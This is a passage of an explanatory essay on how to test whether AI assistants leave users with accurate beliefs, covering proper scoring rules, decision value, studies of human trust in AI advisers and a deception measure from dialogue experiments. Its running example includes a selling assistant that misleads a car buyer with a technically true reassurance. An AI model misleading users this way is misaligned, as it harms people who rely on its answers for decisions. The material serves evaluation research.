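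The benchmark's own receiver was a statistical program that learned from records of messages and the matching states, which few users have. Such a program can also be badly wrong when its listener model does not fit the messages. In a later round, the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, and GPT-5.5 stated the seven theoretical ranges correctly in 80% of its messages at a bias of 0.01. The original program took the first number in each message, so it treated "Interval 7" and "[0.51, 0.74]" as points on the same scale. It gave these messages an informativeness of 0.17, while a corrected program gave them 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.529. The researchers found the error by checking the text of the messages, and they recommend doing this for any benchmark that relies on a learned decoder.

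Scoring the same messages with both a correcting and a trusting receiver would therefore be informative, because the gap between the scores shows how much a user's beliefs depend on knowing the assistant's habits. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also caution that vagueness would not have helped the models against their statistical receiver, so the results do not show how the models would behave where it does help.

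### How far people correct

The Stick Contest made correction about as easy as it can be, because the instructions stated each contestant's incentive and everyone knew how long a stick could be. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, found no correction in a study of messages about politically sensitive facts. Incentives made senders less truthful, but did not change receivers' beliefs or their ratings of the senders' truthfulness. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how wary language models are of persuasion, cites research on people with mixed results. One study found that a model in which listeners reason about an adviser's mind best describes how they weigh advice. Another found that listeners are not wary of speakers who exploit pragmatic inference, which reply B also relies on.

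An AI assistant's record of past answers could help users correct for its faults. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who adopted the AI assistant's answer in the fifth conversation:

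| | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure participants, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident and correct participants, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident and correct participants, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

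Without feedback, the assistant's record made no statistically significant difference (38% versus 48%). With feedback, people adjusted only partly. On a two-choice question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since the listener can pick the other answer. Yet after four known errors, 61% of unsure participants still adopted the assistant's answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of such participants would have switched by chance.

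Participants also could not tell what kind of correction to make. Those who encountered the always-wrong assistant in Experiment 1 rated innocent error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations for its wrong answers, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The distinction matters because a listener should give less weight to an adviser who makes random errors, but should adjust in a particular direction for one with a known bias.

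People were more selective about which answers they accepted when they started out confident. Across the first and last conversations of all four experiments, those who started out 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. But even when participants without feedback resisted a false claim, they did not become more sceptical of the assistant later.

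Trust in AI assistants also started higher than trust in people. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI adviser in the first conversation adopted its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. Listener models fitted to conversations between people may therefore underestimate how much users defer to an assistant.

The study's participants, mostly students, had short conversations in a single session and were not paid for correct answers. People with money or health at stake may be more careful. Still, many users consult an assistant because they don't know the answer and can't quickly check it. For them, the better default in a test is to assume that the listener trusts what the assistant says, unless there is evidence that users know the assistant's habits well enough to correct for them.

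### Language models as stand-in listeners

Asking people is slow and expensive, so some tests have a language model play the user, as Abdulhai and colleagues did to measure belief misalignment. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they were meant to imitate. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six models then received each person's starting view, demographic details, personality traits and the same comments, and predicted the person's final view.

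Five of the six models showed no significant overall lean. Their individual predictions were much less accurate, with average errors between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their views more often than people did, but in smaller steps, and most of them chose the neutral position too often. Pohl and colleagues also cite a study by Rieger and Roesler in which simulated advice-takers moved towards advice far more readily than people did. A simulated user may therefore show a small change in belief where most real users would not change their belief at all.

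The models were also poor at predicting what convinced people. Participants ranked the comments by how convincing they were, and the correlation between their rankings and the models' was close to zero for all six models. This is a serious problem for a test that has to decide which of two phrasings misleads users more. It may be partly because participants disagreed widely, while the models ranked much the same comments highly whichever person they were imitating. If so, simulated users would also understate how differently real users react to the same statement.

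Starting beliefs mattered more than personal details. When the models had to invent a person's initial view from demographic and personality data, all six produced unrealistic distributions of these views, and their predictions of the final views were also significantly off. Removing the personal details while keeping the real initial view had no consistent effect in the three models tested. This suggests that a simulation of the car buyer should start from her actual estimate of 20%, and that her age and personality may add little. Long simulated conversations are also risky, because each new belief becomes the starting point for the next reply and errors can build up. A safer design would take starting beliefs from real users, keep the simulated exchange short, and check a sample of the resulting beliefs against those of people who read the same replies.

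## Scoring the belief a user ends up with

After collecting beliefs from real or simulated users, a tester scores them with a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty to each combination of belief and outcome. The tester averages the penalties over many cases, and a lower average is better. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A buyer who believes the gearbox has a 0.6 probability of being faulty gets a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 if it is faulty and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is sound.

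A scoring rule is proper if no belief has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other belief has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) note that strictly proper rules encourage forecasters to assess the evidence carefully and report what they think. If a proper rule is used to score a user's belief, an assistant cannot improve the expected score by moving the user away from what the evidence supports.

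### Why squared error is proper and absolute error is not

Suppose the event has probability p and the user believes q. The expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term of the last line does not depend on what the user believes. The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. With p = 0.6, even a buyer whose belief q is exactly 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

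An assistant judged by the absolute difference between a user's belief and the outcome can do best by overstating. If a fault has probability p and a buyer believes it has probability q, the expected error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q. This is a straight line in q, so it is lowest when q is 0 or 1. When p is 0.6, a buyer who believes 0.6 has an expected error of 0.48, while one who is certain of a fault has 0.40. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a starker example with an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball, from which one is drawn. Giving each colour a probability of one third produces a total absolute error of 4/3. Giving each a probability of zero is absurd, because one of them must be drawn, yet it reduces the total error to 1.

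The log score is another strictly proper rule. Its penalty is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, so the penalty grows without limit as a user approaches certainty in something false. The table shows the expected scores for the car buyer, with the assistant's evidence supporting a probability of 0.6 and the same assumed beliefs as before.

| | Her probability of a fault | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
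|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A: "about 60% likely to be faulty" | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Silence | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| Reply C: "the gearbox is faulty" | 1 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |
| Reply B: "it passed its last inspection" | 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.82 | 0.59 |

By the Brier score, the overstatement is no better than silence, because both leave the buyer's belief 0.4 away from the probability the evidence supports, in opposite directions. Reply B, which lost no marks on any of the statement checks, is worse than silence. The log score also ranks A best and B below silence, but it puts C last, since there is a 40% chance that the buyer is certain of a fault that doesn't exist. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that different proper scores often rank forecasts differently in practice, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to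 another.

A tester can use these scores without knowing p. If different groups of users hear different replies about the same cars, the term p(1 − p) is the same for every group, so the average difference in their Brier scores depends only on how far their beliefs are from the evidence.

### Two ways for a belief to go wrong

An average score does not show what went wrong. In 1973 Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who later separated forecast quality from value, split the Brier score into three parts:

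Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

To calculate them, a tester groups the cases in which users held the same belief. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that belief and how often the event happened in the group. Resolution is the average squared gap between the group's frequency and the overall frequency. If the event happens in a share f of all cases, base uncertainty is f(1 − f), which no assistant can change.

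Suppose 40 of 100 cars have a faulty gearbox. After talking to an assistant, the buyers of 50 cars believe the chance of a fault is 0.2, and five of those cars are faulty. The buyers of the other 50 believe it is 0.8, and 35 of those are faulty. The true frequencies are 0.1 and 0.7, so both groups are off by 0.1 and the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Both frequencies differ from the overall rate of 0.4 by 0.3, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The base uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16.

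Calibration alone is a poor standard for an assistant. An assistant that told every buyer "40% of these cars have a fault" could produce perfectly calibrated beliefs and still score 0.24, because it would not help anyone tell which cars are faulty.

The split also helps to locate a fault. If the assistant makes the same reassuring remark about good and bad cars, buyers' beliefs lack resolution, and nobody can recover the missing information from those beliefs. If its words distinguish good cars from bad but buyers take them too strongly, their beliefs have calibration error, which a buyer can correct by learning how often "almost certainly faulty" turns out to be right. In the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the models that always added a fixed amount to the number they reported had this correctable kind of fault.

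### From scores to decisions

A squared error has no obvious meaning to someone buying a car. Leonard Savage in 1971 and Mark Schervish in 1989 gave it one by connecting proper scores to decisions.

Levinstein derives the connection from a choice about an umbrella. If Alice takes it, her payoff is −1 when it rains and −2 when it stays dry. If she leaves it, her payoff is −4 when it rains and 0 when it stays dry. Taking the umbrella therefore raises her payoff by 3 in the rain and lowers it by 2 on a dry day, so she should take it when the probability of rain is above 2/5. Only these differences matter to her choice. Dividing them by their sum, 5, gives a loss of 3/5 for getting wet and 2/5 for carrying the umbrella needlessly.

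In any choice between acting and waiting, let c be the probability above which acting is better. The loss from waiting is 1 − c if the event happens, and the loss from acting is c if it doesn't. For the car buyer without an inspection, acting means walking away, and c is 0.25. The loss from one decision is a proper score because believing the true probability always leads to the action with the lower expected loss. It is not strictly proper because all beliefs on the same side of the threshold lead to the same action.

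Now suppose that the user may face any threshold between 0 and 1, and let m(c) be the weight on decisions with threshold c. If the event happens, a user with belief q has wrongly waited in every decision with a threshold above q. If it does not, the user has wrongly acted in every decision with a threshold below q. The total losses are:

If the event happens: ∫ (1 − c) m(c) dc, from q to 1

If it does not: ∫ c m(c) dc, from 0 to q

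If m(c) = 2 for every threshold, the integrals equal (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through this calculation for weather forecasts. If m(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrals equal −ln(q) and −ln(1 − q), which is the log score. Schervish proved that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of this kind. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this result to the Fourier transform, which represents a signal as a sum of simple waves.

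Savage's version starts from the expected score of someone whose belief is exactly right. For the Brier score, this is p(1 − p), a curve that is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. Every proper score has such a curve, and the weight it puts on a threshold is how sharply the curve bends there. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, while the curve for a single decision is two straight lines that meet at the threshold. If the decision has more than two actions, the curve has more bends. When the buyer can pay for an inspection, her curve has two bends, at 0.067 and 0.8, and the first is three times as sharp.

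Accuracy, measured by a proper score, is therefore decision value averaged over decisions that one cannot foresee, with losses in place of payoffs. A mistaken belief does harm only in decisions whose threshold lies between that belief and the true probability. After silence, the buyer would choose wrongly at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, and after reply C at thresholds between 0.6 and 1. The Brier scores tie because these ranges are equally wide, so silence and C do equally badly on average over many possible buyers. But this buyer's threshold without an inspection is 0.25, where silence leads her to the wrong choice and C does not.

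### Choosing which decisions count

Each score weights decision thresholds differently, so choosing a score means choosing how much each decision counts. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. The log score gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5.

Levinstein uses this to answer a question in epistemic utility theory, the branch of philosophy that evaluates beliefs by their accuracy. James Joyce argued that if a person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some other set of beliefs is certain to be more accurate. The argument works only if the measure of accuracy is proper. Levinstein doubts that closeness to the truth can justify this restriction by itself, because absolute error also measures closeness to the truth and is not proper. Decisions can justify it, because a person who values beliefs for the choices they lead to,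 but does not yet know which choices lie ahead, will evaluate beliefs with a proper score.

On this view, no single score is right for every belief. The weight on a threshold should be the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes. Levinstein's examples are a house fire and rain. Whether the chance of a fire is 0.01 or 0.0001 matters a lot to someone buying insurance, so a score for that belief should resemble the log score near zero. It should stop resembling the log score at some smaller probability, because nobody acts differently on one in a million and one in ten million. Decisions about rain mostly depend on whether rain is more likely than not, which favours a score that gives more weight to thresholds near 0.5.

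Other philosophers prefer to leave decisions out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two purely epistemic arguments, by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia, that single out the Brier score. Levinstein's approach seems more useful for testing an assistant, because a developer often knows roughly what users will be deciding. People who describe chest pain to an assistant should seek help even when the chance of a heart attack is small, so a test should weight low thresholds heavily.

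*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows how to adjust the weights while keeping the score proper. It scores AI agents' estimates of their own chance of completing a task, with the weight on threshold c proportional to c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1). With α = 2 and β = 4, most of the weight falls on low thresholds. This raises the penalty for an agent that expects to succeed and then fails, a mistake that can delay a handover to a human. If a tester used those weights to score the car buyer's belief in a fault, silence would add about 20 times as much to the penalty as reply C would, with reply A as the baseline for both. Under the Brier score, silence and reply C add the same amount.

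A tester who doesn't choose how to weight different decisions still uses some weighting. Doctors often judge a diagnostic test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) reports the statistician David Hand's finding that, for a calibrated test, AUC also amounts to an average over decisions, with weights that make little clinical sense. Counting correct yes-or-no answers puts all the weight on one threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probability reports. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the results ranged from 0.55 to 0.86, yet four of the formulas led to the same decision at a threshold of one half.

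Levinstein states three assumptions behind the link between scores and decisions. The user's action must not change the chance of the event, the belief itself must not change it either, and the user must not value a belief for its own sake. Someone who enjoys thinking that their colleagues like them violates the last assumption, and a patient who would rather keep some hope than have an accurate prognosis might too.

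### Serving users one knows nothing about

An assistant with millions of users cannot use weights that suit each of them, and its average score may be good even when it serves some user badly. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a case. Half of a long series of events happen, and a forecaster always announces a probability of 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.20, which looks better than the 0.25 that someone would get by saying 0.5 every time.

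Suppose a bettor must bet for or against each event. A bet for the event gains 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet against it gains 0.1 if it doesn't happen and loses 0.9 if it does. With a constant forecast of 0.5, the bettor always bets for the event and gains 0.4 per round on average. A bettor who trusts the forecaster gains only 0.3, because they bet against the event whenever the forecast is below 0.1 and lose 0.9 when an event happens after a confident forecast of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score has this problem. Even if a forecaster does well on one score, some decision-maker may have done better by using the overall frequency.

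The bettor's trouble comes from the forecaster's overconfidence. If the forecaster had said 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0, both forecasts would have been above 0.1, and the bettor would have bet for the event every time and gained 0.4. Calibration gives this protection to anyone whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Their total regret from trusting the forecasts, compared with always using the overall frequency, is at most four times the total calibration error. The guarantee is modest, since users do no worse than with the overall frequency but may not do any better.

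Calibration is sufficient for this guarantee but not necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define a forecaster's U-calibration error as the largest regret under any bounded proper score. There are infinitely many such scores, but this error is at most twice the largest regret among simple scores that each have a single threshold. A tester can thus look for the worst-served user by checking one threshold at a time.

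Later work strengthened these guarantees. As forecasts accumulate, regret can grow much more slowly for some decisions than for others, but *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that earlier methods gave up this advantage. Over T forecasts, the regret of those methods grew like √T even for squared error, where log T is achievable. Ignoring constants, that is 100 instead of about 9 after 10,000 forecasts. The earlier methods in effect began with about √T invented outcomes, which distorted the early forecasts. The new method starts from the frequency so far and adds a random adjustment that shrinks as outcomes accumulate. Its regret grows at a rate close to √T for every bounded proper score and log T for smooth ones such as the Brier score.

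Users may also want to do more than match the base rate. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, for instance by staying at home whenever the forecast led them to take an umbrella. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when no such replacement would help any user. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for forecasts made in sequence. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu (2024) proposed measuring miscalibration by the largest possible gain from such replacements.

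A tester cannot estimate this measure from a sample. If every forecast in the sample is a slightly different number, the tester can match each one to its own outcome in hindsight, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts look bad. In an example by Bairaktari and colleagues, the measured error stays above 1/9 however large the sample. They instead have users round a forecast before acting on it, so that many cases share the same action. Their new measure puts an upper limit on the regret of such users, and a tester can estimate it from a sample. A simpler version with fixed groups is less precise, but as a practical guide, a tester with 1,000 answers would use about ten groups.

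This theory assumes the user adopts the forecaster's number. Assistants mostly answer in words, so a tester should apply these measures to the beliefs users form. Users who read "70%" as "yes" can end up with badly calibrated beliefs even if the assistant's stated percentages are well calibrated.

### Belief misalignment in dialogues

Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of deception from October 2025, belief misalignment, is an example of scoring induced beliefs in conversation. The conversations concern a list of yes-or-no facts, and the score is:

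Belief misalignment = (final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of speaker's utterances

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the listener's beliefs and the facts. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer first believes that a house has all five features on a list, but it has only three. An honest seller corrects both mistakes in three utterances, so the distance falls from 2 to 0 and the score is −2/3. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

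Besides the house showing, the study used three tasks. In one, a nutritionist advised a patient on how to have more energy, and in another, a charity worker asked someone to donate part of a $2 bonus. In the last, two players divided books, hats and balls that they valued differently. Eight models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families took part. The model that played the listener was not instructed to be suspicious.

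For the 60 dialogues that people rated, 15 from each task, Abdulhai and colleagues compared the human ratings with five automated measures:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| How far the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of utterances that a judge model called deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of utterances that a judge model called false | 0.609 |
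| Judge model's rating of deceptiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Sixty dialogues leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and 0.42 to 0.75 for the count of falsehoods. The result favours measures of the listener's beliefs over counts of falsehoods, but it gives little evidence about which belief measure is best. The amount the listener's beliefs moved did almost as well as belief misalignment, although it doesn't distinguish informing a listener from misleading one. The human judges also read transcripts rather than taking part in the dialogues, and nobody measured what a human listener would have believed.

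Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a model to reduce the score in the house task. The trained model averaged 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training started from the base version of Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions and scored 0.42, so training itself lowered the score by about 74%. The model's reward for the task fell from 0.52 to 0.40. The large drop in the score is unsurprising because the evaluation used the same measure as the training.

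These averages are scores that the paper rescales to lie between 0 and 1, not percentages of listeners misled. Raw scores in the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a listener whose beliefs did not change would score about 0.67, and 0.49 would mean that listeners on average ended up closer to the truth. The comparison between models would still hold, but it would be odd to call the model that scored 0.49 "deceptive".

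The effects of the instructions are also puzzling. In the house task, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averaged 0.68 by default, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest the model may have overcorrected. It is at least as plausible that the measure picks up something other than deception, such as how readily the listener accepts what it hears.

The formula also uses absolute error, an improper scoring rule that would reward overstatement by an assistant with uncertain evidence. This does no harm in the study, because the speaker knows the facts and the best belief is always 0 or 1. The paper's examples record each belief as 0 or 1, so the car buyer's 0.2 after silence and 0.05 after reply B would both become 0. B would then seem to have no effect, and replies A and C would get the same score. Dividing by the number of utterances also distorts the score,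 because a speaker who plants one false belief scores 0.5 after two utterances but only 0.1 after ten.

The formula weights every fact equally, and the tasks treat the facts as unrelated. Abdulhai and colleagues note that related facts could reverse the result. For example, a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms may wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. They left such cases out because people would struggle to judge them reliably. They also acknowledge that the score overstates deception when a listener reads too much into minor cues and understates it when a listener refuses to change their mind.

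Most of these problems have simple remedies. A tester could ask listeners for probabilities, score them with the Brier score, report the total change over the conversation, and use real people for at least part of the sample.

### Which beliefs to ask about, and how

Even with a strictly proper score, someone has to choose the questions. Levinstein adds up the scores for separate beliefs, giving more weight to those likely to matter in a high-stakes decision. Whether it will rain deserves far more weight than whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand. Without such weights, an assistant could improve a buyer's average score by teaching her the colour and number of doors.

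The belief that matters to the user's decision may also differ from the one the conversation was about. Suppose the car buyer would walk away if either the gearbox or the engine were faulty, and gives each fault a probability of 0.2. As Tammet and colleagues note, the probabilities of two events do not settle the probability that at least one of them happens, which here could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. If her threshold is still 0.25, a tester cannot tell whether her beliefs favour buying. It would be better to ask her how likely the car is to need a major repair.

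Yes-or-no questions are easy to answer, but the answers reflect a person's caution as well as their degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a model in which believing something true is worth R and believing something false has a penalty of W. Believing a claim is then worthwhile only if its probability is above W/(R + W). Suppose two people are both 65% sure of a fault. The first has R = 2 and W = 3, which gives a threshold of 0.6, so they answer yes, while the second has R = 1 and W = 2, which gives a threshold of about 0.67, so they answer no.

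Asking for a probability avoids this, but people may answer carelessly if nothing depends on it, so a tester can offer money. In one of Levinstein's examples, a ticket pays $2 if the event happens, and its price is a random amount between $0 and $2. Before showing the buyer the price, a tester could ask for the most she would pay. If she gives the event a probability of 0.6, her best answer is $1.20. Her average loss in dollars, compared with knowing the outcome in advance, equals her Brier score. Someone must eventually open the gearbox to settle the bet, and the method works less well with people who dislike gambling.

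Asking about the buyer's belief can also change it. Reply B reassures her partly by drawing her attention away from the gearbox, and asking about the gearbox draws it back. Hiding the question among others about the tyres and the brakes may reduce the effect. The tester could instead watch whether she buys the car, but her choice shows only whether her belief is above or below her threshold for buying.

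## Measuring what a belief is worth in a decision

A buyer's choice reveals little about her exact belief, but it determines what she gains or loses. The value of information is the increase in her expected payoff from deciding after a signal instead of before it. A signal is anything she might observe before deciding, such as a test result or an assistant's reply. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the concept in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard devoted a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, to it.

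With no inspection available, the buyer's expected payoff from buying at her prior of 0.2 is 1,000 − 4,000 × 0.2 = $200, so she buys. If a mechanic could tell her for certain whether the gearbox is sound, she would buy in the 80% of cases where it is, gaining $1,000, and walk away with nothing in the other 20%. Her expected payoff would be $800, so perfect information is worth $800 − $200 = $600 to her. That is the most she should pay for any information about the gearbox.

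The same calculation works for any probability p of a fault. Below her threshold of 0.25, she would otherwise buy, so perfect information saves her $3,000 if there is a fault, and its expected value is $3,000p. Above the threshold, she would otherwise walk away, so it gains her $1,000 if the gearbox is sound, and its expected value is $1,000(1 − p). The value peaks at $750 at the threshold and falls to zero as she becomes certain either way. It exceeds $200 when p is between 0.067 and 0.8, so she should pay for the $200 inspection only in that range.

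An assistant's evidence is usually imperfect. Suppose it supports a 0.6 chance of a fault for one car in five and a 0.1 chance for the rest, which average to the buyer's 0.2. If the assistant reports these estimates and she believes them, she rejects the riskier cars and buys the others, each with an expected payoff of $600. She averages 0.8 × 600 = $480 per car, which is $280 more than she would get without the assistant. When the inspection is available, the assistant is worth nothing to her, because she would inspect at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6 and its estimates never change what she does.

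### Why free information should not hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short argument that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it correctly. Before the signal arrives, the buyer could decide to ignore it and take whichever action looks best now. If she waits and picks the best action after each possible signal, she does at least as well after every one of them, and therefore on average:

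E[max over actions of E(payoff | signal)] ≥ max over actions of E(payoff)

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best whatever the signal is. The guarantee holds on average, so a particular signal can still lead to a worse outcome. For example, a buyer who hears an accurate "60%" and therefore turns down a car with a sound gearbox loses $1,000 by listening.

Good's argument needs several assumptions. Getting the signal must take no money, time or other resources. Hearing it must not change the payoffs or the chance of a fault. The buyer must choose the best action for her new belief. She must also reach that belief correctly, which requires her to know how likely each signal is in each state. A listener who misreads the speaker violates this last assumption.

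The selling assistant from the comparison of listeners says "it passed its last inspection" about every car, so the remark carries no information. A trusting buyer thinks the assistant would probably have mentioned a fault, so she lowers her probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.04 and buys without an inspection. At the true probability of 0.2, her expected payoff falls from $600 to $200. She expected listening to help because, if the assistant had been as cooperative as she thought, its remarks would have raised her expected payoff from $600 to $700. Good's theorem correctly describes the gain she expects, but it doesn't protect her from a loss if her model of the speaker is wrong.

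Information can also do harm when the speaker is sincere. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse "correlation neglect", which means treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence. Suppose the buyer has read an owner's report of a kind that is three times as common for sound cars as for faulty ones. She correctly lowers her probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.077 and still pays for an inspection. The assistant has read the same report and tells her that it points to a sound gearbox. If she counts this as new evidence of equal strength, she lowers her probability to 0.027 and skips the inspection. This reduces her expected payoff by about $31, even though everything she heard was true.

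### Comparing two assistants

The value of a signal depends on the decision, but some signals are better than others for every decision. David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. This means that someone who sees only the first signal could produce the second by adding random noise or merging messages, without knowing anything more about the state. For example, if one assistant puts the risk at "60%" for some cars and "10%" for others, an assistant that says "there is some risk" about every car gives a garbled version of those estimates. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, links the theorem to several later fields, including information design and active learning.

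The easy half of the theorem is that a buyer with the better signal can always match the payoff of the worse one, because she could garble her signal herself and then act as she would have with the worse one. The harder half is the converse, that if neither signal is a garbled version of the other, each is better for some decision.

Two imaginary assistants show how this can happen. The first warns about every faulty gearbox, but also about half of the sound ones. The second never raises a false alarm, but misses half of the faults. The buyer starts at 0.2 and knows both assistants' error rates.

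| | Anxious assistant | Reserved assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a fault after a warning | 0.33 | 1 |
| Probability of a fault without a warning | 0 | 0.11 |
| Value with no inspection on offer | $200 | $300 |
| Value with an inspection on offer for $200 | $80 | $20 |

When the buyer can't inspect a car, the anxious assistant scares her away from many sound ones. When she can inspect, its false alarms cost her nothing, because she would have inspected those cars anyway. For the 40% of cars it doesn't warn her about, she knows the gearbox is sound and saves the $200 fee. The reserved assistant saves her the fee only when it warns her, which happens for 10% of cars.

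The reserved assistant also has the better average Brier score, 0.09 against 0.13. A tester who relied on that score would recommend the less useful assistant to a buyer who can get an inspection, because the score averages over many possible thresholds and the buyer's are not typical. Unless one assistant's answers are a garbled version of the other's, ranking the two requires an assumption about what their users have to decide.

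### The four replies in dollars

The assistant's four options can now be given a price. Its evidence about this car supports a 0.6 chance of a fault. At that probability, buying has an expected payoff of 1,000 − 2,400 = −$1,400, inspecting has 800 − 600 = $200, and walking away has zero. Combining these with the action each reply leads to gives its decision value:

| | No inspection on offer | Compared with silence | Inspection on offer | Compared with silence |
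|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | −$1,400 | – | $200 | – |
| Reply A: "about 60% likely to be faulty" | $0 | +$1,400 | $200 | $0 |
| Reply B: "it passed its last inspection" | −$1,400 | $0 | −$1,400 | −$1,600 |
| Reply C: "the gearbox is faulty" | $0 | +$1,400 | $0 | −$200 |

The overstatement in reply C is harmless if the buyer can only buy or walk away, because she would have walked away with the accurate estimate too. If she can inspect the car, the overstatement costs her $200. There is a 40% chance that the gearbox is sound and the car is worth $1,000 to her, and she gives up that chance because she thinks she already knows the gearbox's condition. A tester who used only the version without an inspection would find no difference between A and C.

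The baseline matters as much as the list of options. A comparison with silence measures what the assistant changed. By that measure, reply B does no harm in the version without an inspection, because the buyer would have made the mistake anyway. Reply A, the most accurate of the four, adds nothing when an inspection is available, because her own doubt was enough to make her inspect. Regret measures how far her payoff falls short of the best available on the assistant's evidence, and for reply B it is $1,400 in one version and $1,600 in the other. For a question about honesty, regret seems the fairer measure of reply B, because the assistant had evidence that would have saved her from the purchase but told her something else.

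Silence is worth −$1,400 in the table, while buying was worth +$200 by the buyer's own estimate. The figures differ because they rest on different evidence. If one car in five looks this risky to the assistant, as assumed above, reporting its estimates gains $1,400 on those cars and nothing on the rest, so the average gain is again $280.

### Three places to lose value

When a user does worse than the evidence allows, a tester will want to know where the value went. Four payoffs are enough to find out, each averaged over many cases:

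- Evidence payoff: what an ideal decision-maker would earn with the assistant's evidence and the user's own knowledge.
- Words payoff: what an ideal listener would earn with the user's knowledge and the assistant's words, knowing exactly how the assistant uses them.
- Belief payoff: what the user would earn by taking the best action for the belief she actually formed.
- Action payoff: what she earns from the action she actually takes.

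The total shortfall is then a sum:

Evidence − action = (evidence − words) + (words − belief) + (belief − action)

The first bracket is the loss from information that never reached the user, the second is the loss from forming the wrong belief from the words, and the third is the loss from acting badly on that belief. Only the third can be negative on average, if a mistaken action happens to make up for a mistaken belief.

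Suppose three car buyers, none of whom can get an inspection, each earn $200 on average when the evidence would allow $480. The first buyer's assistant says "it passed its last inspection" about every car. The second buyer's assistant says "some risk" about the worse cars and "a little risk" about the others, but she hears no difference and keeps her estimate of the risk at 20%. The third buyer's assistant says "60%" or "10%", and she believes it but likes the colour so much that she buys regardless. A test based only on payoffs would score the three assistants the same. Yet the first assistant should say more, the second should use clearer words, and the third may have nothing to fix. The third buyer may not have made a mistake either, since the tester may have left her enjoyment of the car's colour out of her payoffs.

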